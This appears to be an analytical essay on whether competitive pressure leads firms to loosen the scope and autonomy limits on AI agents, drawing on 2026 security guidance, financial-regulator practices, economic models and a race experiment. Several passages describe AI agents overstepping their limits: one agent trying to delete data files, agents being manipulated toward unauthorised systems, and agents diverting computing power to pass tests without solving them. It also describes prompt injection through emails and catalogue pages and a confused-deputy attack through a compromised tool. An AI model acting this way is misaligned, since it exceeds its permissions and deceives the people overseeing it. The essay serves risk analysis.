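# Competitive pressure and whether firms confine AI agents to low-risk uses

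## What organisations are advised to do with AI agents, and how compliance can be measured

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, changing records or sending messages. Government security agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, to give them narrow permissions, and to have a person approve any action with serious consequences. Following this advice takes staff time and rules out some work that agents could do. A firm whose rivals place fewer limits on their agents could fall behind on cost or speed, so competition might push firms to relax their own limits. Evidence that firms are letting agents do more would not by itself show that competition is the reason, because a firm may also give an agent more work after finding that the agent does it well.

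### From chatbot to agent

A company could use either a chatbot or an agent to handle supplier invoices. With a chatbot, a clerk pastes in an invoice, asks whether it matches the purchase order, reads the answer, and then enters the invoice in the accounts or queries it. An agent is connected to the mailbox, the accounting system and perhaps the bank, and an incoming email is enough to start it. A large language model (the text-producing AI behind chatbots) generates a request to open the attachment. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the contents to the model, which generates the next request, such as looking up the purchase order. This cycle repeats until the invoice is in the ledger or the supplier is paid.

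Older automation could also pay invoices, but it followed rules that a programmer had written in advance. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, published by FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, describes agents as planning and acting "without predefined rules or logic programming". This slightly overstates the case, since a company can put fixed rules around the model, but it does explain why an agent can handle an invoice in an unfamiliar layout and why nobody can list in advance everything the agent might do.

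A company controls its AI agent mainly through scope and autonomy. Scope is the tasks, data and systems that the company lets the agent touch, such as the invoice mailbox but not the payroll. Autonomy is how much the agent does without a person approving or directing each step. The two can vary independently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes one agent that can only call a calculator but runs continuously and unsupervised, and another that has many tools but asks its user for feedback along the way.

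The essay ranks autonomy in five levels by the role left to the user. As an operator, the clerk does the invoices and asks the agent for help with difficult ones. As a collaborator, the clerk divides the pile with the agent. As a consultant, the clerk comments on the agent's plan and answers its questions while the agent does the processing. As an approver, the clerk signs off what the agent proposes, and as an observer, the clerk watches. The essay argues that developers choose the level and can choose a low one even for a very capable agent. Better models may make it attractive to move the company's invoice agent up a level, but someone still has to decide to do it.

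Two familiar safeguards limit an agent's scope and autonomy. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. To match bills with orders, the invoice agent has to read both and write a draft entry, but it does not need to release payments or change a supplier's bank details. Human in the loop means that a person must approve or check an action before it takes effect. Typically the agent issues an approval prompt, a request for permission to take one specific action, such as paying £4,000 to a named supplier. The company can also choose auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking each time.

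How much this matters depends on the task. A low-risk task is one whose failure would do little harm, could be undone and would expose no sensitive data. Sorting invoices by supplier probably qualifies, but changing a supplier's account number does not. Suppose a fraudulent email asks for such a change and the agent makes it, although the company never meant the agent to handle requests of that kind. This is a scope violation, an action outside what the organisation intended to allow, even if the agent's permissions allowed it. If the agent also leaks the supplier's bank details and the supplier bears the cost, the result is external harm, which is damage to customers or others that the firm does not pay for.

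### The joint guidance of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 six cyber security agencies from five countries issued joint guidance called *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They addressed it to government, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. The web page introducing the guidance lists its audience as large organisations, infrastructure and government (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), so it is not aimed mainly at small firms that use agents for tasks such as invoicing.

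The guidance has no legal force of its own. In a closing disclaimer, the agencies describe the material as general, warn against treating it as legal advice, and accept no responsibility for losses from relying on it. Most firms that adopt a limit because of the guidance are therefore following a voluntary safety practice, meaning a restriction that no law or contract compels, although regulators and insurers have ways to enforce similar limits.

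In their introduction, the agencies tell organisations never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and add that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering whether a repetitive job needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping a low-value process may carry less risk. They recommend phased deployment, starting an agent with little access and autonomy and adding more over time. They want a person to approve high-impact actions beforehand, such as system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. Designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

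In their conclusion, the agencies ask organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature. This affects competition because a firm that complies gives up some of the technology's benefit in return only for lower risk, and part of that risk would have fallen on other people anyway.

One scenario in the guidance resembles the invoice example. An organisation deploys an agent to manage procurement approvals and messages to vendors, with broad access to financial systems, email and contract files. It checks the agent's permissions once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's excessive privileges, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, because the activity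 appears in the logs as a trusted agent's normal work. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for this pattern, in which someone with few rights gets a more privileged program to act for them.

The agencies made this scenario up, so it isn't evidence of how often such things happen. But the organisation in it grants the broad access "to reduce friction", and no competitor is mentioned, so convenience alone is enough to produce an over-privileged agent in this case.

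Attackers can also target an agent through the material it reads. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document, hoping the model will treat them as commands. The agencies give the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. An invoice agent routinely opens documents from strangers, so even its simplest duties are hard to call low-risk unless its permissions are also narrow.

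### A strict reading and a staged reading

Compliance is hard to check because the agencies' guidance is inconsistent. In the introduction they limit agents to low-risk tasks, but they go on to explain how to run agents on riskier ones. They advise requiring several agents to agree before a moderate-stakes action, and adding human approval for a high-stakes one. They also advise operators to separate "high-risk agents" into distinct domains, and to use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's scope and when to roll it back. The conclusion recommends incremental deployment "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which suggests that other tasks will follow. Even the first sentence of the introduction describes agents as increasingly used in critical infrastructure and defence.

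The advice can be read strictly, as a ban on any use of agents for high-risk or sensitive work. It can also be read as allowing an organisation to widen an agent's scope in stages, with evidence at each stage and human approval for high-impact actions.

The plainest sentence in the document supports the strict reading, which can also explain much of the rest. Phased deployment might mean handling more invoices and more suppliers within the same low-risk task. Approval checkpoints might be there to catch a dangerous action that turns up in a low-risk task. On its web page, the Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations both to deploy agents incrementally and to limit them to low-risk tasks, apparently seeing no conflict between the two.

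Other passages are harder to reconcile with a permanent limit to low-risk tasks. The agencies ask for mechanisms to ensure that agents approved for low-risk tasks "cannot autonomously progress into higher-risk activities", and the word "autonomously" does not rule out a person approving them for riskier work. Detailed controls for high-stakes actions would also have little purpose if agents were never involved in such actions. In its announcement of the guidance, CISA (2026) stressed limits on access, layered defences and monitoring, and left out the instruction to keep to low-risk tasks. The staged reading therefore seems to fit the whole document better, though an auditor or journalist who quoted the introduction against a firm would be quoting it correctly.

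The agencies never define "low-risk", which makes compliance harder to measure. The closest they come is a recommendation to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, so each organisation has to decide for itself which actions count as low-risk.

Whether a company complies can depend on which reading is used. For example, the invoice agent might pay bills under £500 on its own and request approval for larger ones. On the strict reading, the company is in breach because the agent moves money, and it may have been in breach from the first day if the invoices carried bank details that count as sensitive. On the staged reading, the company did roughly what the agencies recommend if it began with draft entries, measured the error rate and only then allowed small payments, but not if it switched everything on at once.

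### What financial regulators ask for

Financial authorities' advice is closer to the staged reading. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), on 10 June 2026. The Board offered financial firms a menu of 12 practices and asked for human oversight suited to the importance, risk, autonomy and complexity of each use. The Star, in *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), reported that the draft called for human approval of high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds. A bank whose invoice agent pays small bills alone and asks for approval to pay large ones would largely follow the Board's suggestions but breach the strict reading of the cyber agencies'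 advice.

An agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal. TechInformed reported in *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* that the Board considered it impractical to monitor agents' decisions in real time as their use grows. The Board was therefore interested in deciding beforehand which actions to prohibit and which to send to a person.

The final version, of 15 October 2026, went further. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the Board now wants clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and more intensive oversight where the risk is higher. It also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. In a case study from the final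 report, described in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found these problems before they caused any damage, which is the purpose of the staged approach.

These practices are voluntary too. FINRA had already named similar concerns in its 2026 oversight report, including agents acting without human approval or beyond the scope their users intended. The Financial Stability Board wrote in its draft that financial institutions adopt AI to "boost their competitive position", improve efficiency and manage risk. That remark is about AI in general and does not show that competition leads anyone to loosen the limits on an agent already in use.

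### Measuring compliance

Under either reading, five features of an agent's use can be observed, at least in principle, but no single kind of evidence covers all five.

| What to measure | In the invoice example | Evidence that can show it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | Sorting invoices, or releasing payments | Surveys, studies of the teams that build agents, usage records | Respondents judge for themselves what is low-risk, and a record of an action may not show the stakes |
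| Sensitivity of data | Order numbers, or suppliers' bank details | Surveys, access audits, incident reports | Sensitive details turn up inside ordinary documents |
| Permissions granted | Read-only access to the mailbox, or full control of the accounts | Access audits, studies of builders, post-mortems after a breach | Outsiders rarely have access to a firm's settings |
| Approval before action | A prompt before each payment, or auto-approve | Usage records, surveys | A click on "approve" does not prove that anyone checked the invoice |
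| Reversibility | A draft entry that a clerk can delete, or a completed bank transfer | Recovery tests, incident reports | Mistakes that staff quietly undo may never reach a public report |

A company's written policy, the permissions its staff have configured and the actions its agent takes can all differ. Surveys mostly record the policy, or what a manager believes it to be. In the agencies' procurement scenario, a manager could have described a sensible approval process in good faith while the agent had far more access than its work required. Usage records are closer to what agents actually do, but they cover only the users of the product or company that supplied them. Incident reports can document a scope violation in detail, but they do not show how many other agents ran with the same permissions and did no harm. A rise in incidents might therefore mean looser limits or more agents.

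Firms that follow the guidance would hold much of the missing evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask firms to log tool calls, decisions and changes of privilege, and to audit the logs for drift. But the agencies caution that AI agents can start secondary tasks and create sub-agents that operators do not always see, so even a careful company may undercount what its agents do.

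The staged reading requires more evidence to check than the strict one. A single observation of an agent handling payments can show that a firm has breached the strict reading. To judge a firm by the staged reading, an investigator needs to know the order of events, including what the firm had learned each time before it expanded the agent's scope. A company that turned on auto-approve after six months of clean results would look the same in the seventh month's usage records as one that turned it on the first afternoon.

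The five measures also don't show why a firm made a change. An access audit can establish that the invoice agent gained the power to release payments in March, but not whether the finance director was worried about a rival, short of staff or satisfied with the agent's work. To find out whether competition caused the change, researchers need to compare firms that face different degrees of competition, vary the competition in an experiment, or get an account of the decision from the people who made it.

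## Economic models of why firms widen an agent's scope

A company that uses an AI agent can pay people to check the agent's work or pay for the mistakes that nobody catches. Economists can write this choice as a short formula, then add harm to outsiders, then competitors, then better AI, to see how each changes the company's decision. This can show what competition would add to the reasons a firm already has for relaxing its limits on the agent, but not how real firms behave, because nobody has measured most of the quantities.

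### The cost of checking an agent's work

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a formula for a single firm. Let a be the share of the agent's actions that nobody reviews, so that at a = 0 a person approves everything and at a = 1 the agent runs on auto-approve. Let c be the cost of reviewing one action, h the firm's expected loss from one unreviewed action, and β (beta) the rate at which errors spread. The expected cost per action is

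c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The first part is the cost of review and the second is the loss from errors. The loss grows faster than *a* because an uncaught mistake can affect later actions that nobody checks either. In a hypothetical example from the book, a purchasing agent reads a supplier's catalogue page containing a hidden instruction to treat a rival supplier as unavailable. It places forty orders at 20 per cent above the market price before the monthly review. A clerk who misread the same page would probably have placed one bad order.

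To find the cheapest value of a, suppose the firm raises it slightly. The firm saves c in review costs and adds h(1 + 2βa) in expected losses. Costs are lowest where the two are equal, which gives

a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

The formula applies only if its result lies between 0 and 1. If h is at least as large as c, even the first unreviewed action costs at least as much as a review, so the firm should review everything. If c is at least h(1 + 2β), even the last and riskiest action costs no more to leave unreviewed than to review, so the firm should review nothing. Darapaneni and colleagues discuss only the first limit and conclude that full autonomy does not pay when errors spread, but by their formula it does pay if reviews are expensive enough. If errors do not spread (β = 0), the firm should review everything or nothing.

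Suppose the company with the invoice agent pays £2 for a clerk to check each invoice (c = 2). One unreviewed invoice in a hundred goes wrong and costs the company £100, an average of £1 per unreviewed invoice (h = 1), and β = 1. Then a* = (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5, so the company checks half the invoices. Its average cost per invoice is £1.75, made up of £1 for reviews and 75p for errors. The average would be £2 if it checked every invoice or none.

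The agent's scope depends on the same costs that set its autonomy in the formula. Suppose a clerk can do either of two jobs by hand for £1.90 an item, and the agent itself costs almost nothing to run. The company gives the agent the routine invoices, which then cost £1.75 each. If the expected loss h on payments is £3, the company keeps the agent away from them, because the cheapest safe arrangement is to check every payment at £2, which is more than the clerk costs. If h fell to £1, the company would hand payments over too. Darapaneni and colleagues also expect autonomy to differ for each kind of action, with the law fixing it at zero for some decisions about people.

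A firm can use records of past decisions to choose which of an agent's actions go unreviewed. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, used a multinational company's log of 251,734 purchasing cases to simulate an agent that chose each next step from past practice. The agent passed a decision to a person if the log held few similar cases, if similar cases had led to many different next steps, or if a lot of money was involved. Even a log this large had gaps. Once Pal and Bhattacharya took account of details such as the value of the order, about one decision in eight had fewer than 1,000 precedents. They counted a step as correct if it matched what had happened in the log, so their results do not show how much a wrong step would have cost.

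There is also some evidence that errors cluster. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) studied 163 sessions of coding agents at work and 950 test runs in which agents faced conflicting goals. In both sets, taking earlier errors into account improved predictions of later ones. An agent's false belief may stay in its working text and distort the next step, though a hard task would also produce several errors close together. The analysis was exploratory, and it supports a β above zero but does not estimate its size. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated any of the numbers in their formula from a real deployment.

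### Harm to others and competition

So far the company has counted only its own losses. Suppose its unreviewed mistakes also cost suppliers and customers an average of £1.50 each, and that this external harm spreads in the same way. The total expected harm is £2.50 per unreviewed invoice, which is more than the £2 cost of a check, so the best choice for everyone together is a = 0. The company still chooses a = 0.5, which saves it 25p per invoice compared with checking everything but costs other people about £1.13. Even without competitors, the company gives the agent too much autonomy because other people bear part of the cost.

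Now suppose that slower firms lose customers to faster ones, so each unreviewed action is worth an extra £1 to the company. The company gives up that £1 whenever it checks an action, which has the same effect as adding £1 to the review cost. The best choice becomes (2 + 1 − 1) / 2 = 1, and the company stops checking altogether.

If the £1 comes entirely from rivals, competition can leave every firm worse off. Suppose two identical firms each leave half their actions unreviewed, at a cost of £1.75 per action. One moves to full autonomy. Its own costs rise to £2, but it takes 50p per action from the other firm, so its net cost falls to £1.50. The other firm's cost rises to £2.25, which it can cut to £2 by copying its rival. Both firms then bear a cost of £2 per action, and outsiders' losses have risen from about £1.13 to £3 per action. Both firms would gain from a common limit, but a firm that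 adopted it alone would lose 25p per action.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a similar trap for firms that replace staff with AI. Each firm gains from its own automation, but the lost wages reduce spending across the market. Competing firms therefore automate more than they would if they decided together, even though every firm can see the effect. The model concerns lost demand rather than accidents, but it suggests that warning firms about a shared harm may not be enough to change their behavior.

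The strength of this argument depends on how much business a company wins by working faster. If each unreviewed action were worth 25p instead of £1, the company would leave 62.5 per cent of actions unreviewed, not all of them. Faster invoice processing is also unlikely to win customers, since few buyers know or care how quickly a company matches its bills. Speed might win more business in answering customers or writing software.

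### Wider autonomy without competition

If the company again has no competitors and buying a better model cuts the agent's costly mistakes by a third, h falls from £1 to about 67p and the harm to outsiders falls in proportion. The company's best choice is again a = 1. The table compares this case with the earlier ones and adds one in which experienced reviewers are scarce and a check costs £3.

| Situation | Review cost | Firm's expected loss per unreviewed action, before errors spread | Gain from outpacing rivals | Share left unreviewed | Firm's cost per action, leaving out any gain from rivals | Cost including harm to others |
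|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | £2 | £1 | None | 0.5 | £1.75 | £2.88 |
| Best choice for everyone | £2 | £1 | None | 0 | £2.00 | £2.00 |
| Competition | £2 | £1 | £1 | 1 | £2.00 | £5.00 |
| Better model | £2 | 67p | None | 1 | £1.33 | £3.33 |
| Scarce reviewers | £3 | £1 | None | 1 | £2.00 | £5.00 |

The last three companies have all switched to auto-approve, so their usage records would look much the same. Rising autonomy therefore does not prove that competition is responsible. Rising losses do not prove it either. With the better model, the company's losses from errors rise from 75p to £1.33 per action because it has stopped checking, even though each action is safer than before. The company is still better off overall, but other people are not, and the best choice for everyone would still be to review about nine actions in ten.

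Total costs are one way to tell whether firms widen their agents' autonomy because the agents have improved or only to keep up with each other. Costs should fall in the first case, but firms may save nothing in the second. The two are difficult to separate in practice because agents improve while firms compete.

Weak review has a similar effect. The formula assumes that a reviewer catches every error. If reviewers in the original example catch only half, each check is worth less, and the company's best choice rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A firm might then drop approval prompts because it notices staff clicking through them.

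A firm can also misjudge the risk. Suppose the £1 of expected loss per invoice comes entirely from one invoice in 10,000 going wrong and costing £10,000. A careful company might watch its agent handle 1,000 invoices before relaxing the checks, and it would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no loss. It would have followed the security agencies' advice, read as allowing autonomy to expand in stages, and still given the agent too much autonomy.

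Better AI can also lead a firm to check more of the work. If new tools cut the clerk's cost of reviewing an invoice from £2 to £1.50, the company would leave only a quarter of the invoices unreviewed. The share a firm checks rises or falls depending on whether AI improves faster at helping people check the work or at doing it.

### Making the firm pay

Liability raises h, the company's expected loss per unreviewed action. If the law made the invoice company pay for two thirds of the harm to outsiders, h would rise from £1 to £2 and the company would go back to checking everything. Liability can also offset competitive pressure. With full liability, h would be £2.50, and even a company that gains £1 from each unreviewed action would leave only one in ten unreviewed.

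*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) comes closest to modelling firms that merely use agents. Each firm decides how many agents to deploy and how much to spend on verifying their work. It spends more on verification if it runs more agents or has to pay for more of the damage, and less if the agents are better aligned, meaning they behave more as people intended. As the price a firm pays for unverified failures approaches zero, its verification budget falls "toward the minimum feasible level". That price includes damage to reputation as well as legal claims. A company that overpays its suppliers loses money even without a lawsuit, so verification spending is most likely to collapse completely where nearly all the harm falls on outsiders.

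Liability fails when a firm is what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to compensate its victims. Suppose the harm to outsiders comes from rare accidents that each cost ten times what the invoice company owns. Even under full liability, the company would expect to pay only a tenth of that harm. Its h would be £1.15, and it would leave 37 per cent of its actions unreviewed, when the best share for everyone is zero. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence of this effect in environmental liability. Compulsory insurance can help, because a firm has little reason to voluntarily buy cover for damages it could never pay.

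Liability also fails when nobody can trace the harm. In the purchasing example, the bad orders had several causes. A supplier planted the text, the software let the agent read it, the model followed it, and the company gave the agent power to order and checked only once a month. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that no liability rule can work without a record linking each action to its sources. The security agencies ask firms to keep such records, but the records also make it easier for victims to prove a claim, so the threat of liability could discourage firms from keeping them. Even when the record is clear, the people behind an agent may be abroad, insolvent or hard to find, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out.

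Firms do not necessarily spend too little on checking. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models agents that divert some of a firm's computing power to an unauthorised goal, such as passing a test without solving the problem. Owners can discourage this by paying for verification. If all owners pay for more verification, agents do more useful work, firms want more staff to complement that work, and wages rise. Higher wages make the agents' useful work less profitable, which partly restores their incentive to divert. In this model, extra verification alone may not make people better off, but a coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can. The result depends on agents giving weight to the firm's profits, so it is of limited use for understanding agents that make simple errors, such as misreading an invoice.

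### Race models

The idea that competition makes AI less safe comes mostly from models of the companies that develop it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the original version, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A losing team gets 1 − e from a rival's safe win, where e measures the enmity between teams.

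Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team slightly reduces its safety level s, its chance of winning rises by the size of the reduction divided by μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, where e is the enmity between teams. But a disaster also becomes more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in n with n teams. Weighing the two, each team chooses s = μ / (en), up to a maximum of 1, which is full safety. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. If the two teams had half the enmity, both would choose full safety.

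Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information can increase the danger. If each of the two hostile teams learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time and respond to each other's changes. Safety research advances at a fixed pace. If either firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

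Whether firms race or slow down depends on the size of the shared risk. In one numerical example, safety advances at half the speed of a racing firm. If the risk, measured as a rate per unit of time, is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a slower pace together. Above 1, constant racing is not stable, because a leading firm gains by slowing down even if its rival does not. Between those values, the firms could settle into either constant racing or a slower shared pace. At a risk of 0.9, a firm that slows down for a while against a rival that always races earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced too. That loss is enough to keep both racing, although both would earn more if they slowed down together.

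Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model because a firm that can hide its progress for some time can build a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and his co-authors reached a different conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose a safety level only once. Knowing more helps a team decide when to cut corners, and no team can respond afterwards.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of competition from that of ignoring harm to others. In an illustrative scenario, three racing labs pass through a dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, while a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. Gan then removes the contest for commercial leadership but lets each lab keep ignoring part of the risk it creates. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, removing the contest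 eliminates over 90 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. The contest's share is lower if Gan removes the ignored risk first, and the average across the two orders is 65 percent. These numbers rest on assumptions about future AI, not measurements, but the method could be useful for studying ordinary firms, which may also relax their limits on AI agents for both reasons at once.

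### From firms that develop AI to firms that use it

Only some of these assumptions fit a company that buys and uses an agent. A lab in a race model can win a huge prize by finishing first, while the invoice company can save some money each month and its rivals can soon buy the same agent. The company can also turn approval prompts back on if auto-approve goes badly, whereas a team that loses Armstrong's race has no second chance. Both differences suggest that ordinary users of AI face weaker pressure.

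In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms sometimes slow down because a disaster would ruin them both. Companies that use AI agents have less reason for this restraint. If an agent at one company pays a fraudulent invoice, the company's competitors lose nothing and may pick up its customers. Companies share a risk mainly when they depend on the same model or supplier, or when one company's accident could bring new rules for the whole industry.

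The secrecy in these models applies almost completely to companies using AI agents. Competitors and customers can see a company's prices and delivery times but not its approval settings. A company that checks every agent action therefore finds it hard to get credit for it, and cannot easily tell whether its rivals have stopped checking. The basic trade-off between safety and speed also applies wherever human review is what slows the work down.

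In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, and the experts placed competitive dynamics among the five most severe. But the survey defined this risk as a race between AI developers or states, so the ratings provide little evidence of how strongly competition affects companies that use agents, for example in their accounts departments.

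### Will firms keep control?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect market forces to play a large part in keeping people in control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they write that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". In terms of the invoice example, they expect h to stay high enough for firms to care about it. They want regulation to support this and to cover cases where firms do not bear the cost of accidents.

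They expect firms to use controls such as audits, monitoring, narrow permissions, reversible actions and automatic shut-offs, rather than have people approve every action. They think approving every action gives up most of the benefit of automation, so a firm that requires it will either end up rubber-stamping or lose out to a less safe competitor. A firm could therefore stop approving individual actions and still keep control in the sense they mean.

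Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit took more risks and failed. They believe safety helped cause these results. This is some evidence that carelessness can hurt a company, but Cruise fell behind in large part because a regulator took away its licence. Crashes are also public and easy to trace to a company, whereas a supplier whose bank details leak may never learn which customer's agent was responsible.

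Narayanan and Kapoor accept that races to the bottom on safety have been common, in industries from steamboats to meatpacking, wherever firms could pass the costs of poor safety to others. They worry more about races to deploy AI than about races to develop it. Their optimism therefore depends on firms bearing the costs of their own failures.

Other writers expect competition to remove human checks. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over the economy, government and culture without any sudden leap in AI. Replacing people may look sensible in each case, but together these changes weaken the formal controls on institutions and the informal influence people have because institutions need their labour. Organisations that keep people involved lose out to those that do not. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, makes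 a similar evolutionary argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that businesses that hand more decisions to AI grow at the expense of others, so the practice spreads even if few people want it to.

These arguments hold only if removing people brings a large and lasting gain, like the £1 in the invoice example, and AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If agents stopped improving while they still made expensive mistakes, the cost of those mistakes could stop firms from removing more people while people still checked a good deal of the work.

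Catalini and colleagues suggest another way checks could disappear. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it. If agents take over junior work, fewer people learn to check it, and review becomes more expensive. In the invoice example, raising the cost of review from £2 to £3 was enough to end it altogether. A firm could reach that point without pressure from rivals, although competition would make it less willing to pay for training.

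Both sides agree that approval prompts will become rarer, so a decline in prompts would not show which side is right. They disagree about what will replace the prompts and what will happen after a costly failure.

| Kind of evidence | If the cost of errors keeps firms careful | If competition removes human checks | What both would expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on rivalry | People stay careful when they pay for their own failures | People take more risk against a rival even when they pay for failures | More risk when someone else pays |
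| Surveys of organisations | Limits on high-stakes work last until agents become reliable | Limits loosen first in the most competitive markets | More firms using agents |
| Studies of teams that build agents | Narrow permissions, monitoring and ways to undo actions replace prompts | Teams remove prompts and put little in their place | Fewer prompts |
| Usage records | People give agents more freedom after good results and take it back after bad ones | Autonomy grows faster than reliability and rarely shrinks | Autonomy rising over time |
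| Incident reports | Firms narrow an agent's access after a loss and keep it narrow | Firms soon restore the access because rivals never paused | More incidents as agents multiply |
| Voluntary programmes | Limits last where failures are costly and visible | Limits collapse after an important competitor leaves | Weak limits where nobody can check compliance |

The two forecasts also cover different periods. Narayanan and Kapoor's can look wrong early on, while firms are still learning what failures cost. Kulveit and Hendrycks describe a slow process across whole societies, so a few years of careful behaviour by companies would not refute them. Both arguments depend on how a firm responds when a less careful rival starts to do better, and evidence about today's agents bears most directly on that step.

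## Experiments on rivalry and on human approval

Competition can lead firms to remove human checks on AI agents only if people take more risks when a rival does. It also matters how well the checks work, because a firm loses little safety by dropping one that rarely stops anything. Researchers have tested these two points separately. Players in the race experiment did not supervise AI agents, while the people who approved agents' actions were not competing with anyone.

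### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online to play companies racing to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

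Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Their chance of a setback was the share of their moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 27 each if the maximum risk was 60 per cent, and 7 if it was 90 per cent. But a player whose rival always chose Safe could choose Unsafe once, win by half a step, and expect about 99 points even in the 90 per cent group. The game therefore rewarded choosing Unsafe once more than choosing it every round.

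Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, putting them on public record before collecting data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict that player's moves. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. Because these early results had not matched their model, the experimenters later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, where the share was 64 per cent. Players therefore did respond to risk, but not to the difference between 60 and 90 per cent.

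Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had just chosen it, after adjusting for the player's own last move, the risk group and the state of the race.

The result behind the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's opening move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

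These later findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers chose what to test after seeing the data. Testing 20 unrelated patterns at the usual 5 per cent threshold gives about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one by luck. Luck could easily explain the result about falling behind, but is less likely to explain the response to rivals, where p was about 0.001 in the fullest versions of the main analysis. However, that response was weaker and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057) in the type of model that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others.

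Players were paired at random, so the connection between their moves is another reason to believe that they reacted to each other. The analysis cannot establish how strong the reaction was, because a rival's Unsafe move may itself have been a response to the player's earlier moves.

### From players to companies

Fernández Domingos and Han gave every player a rival and the same prize to win, so their experiment does not show that competition made people less safe overall. People playing alone might also have chosen Unsafe often, because Unsafe paid more in every round.

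The game also differs from the situation of companies that use AI agents in how much rivals can see. After each round, players saw exactly what their rival had done, and the experiment's strongest result depends on that information. Companies can rarely see each other's approval settings.

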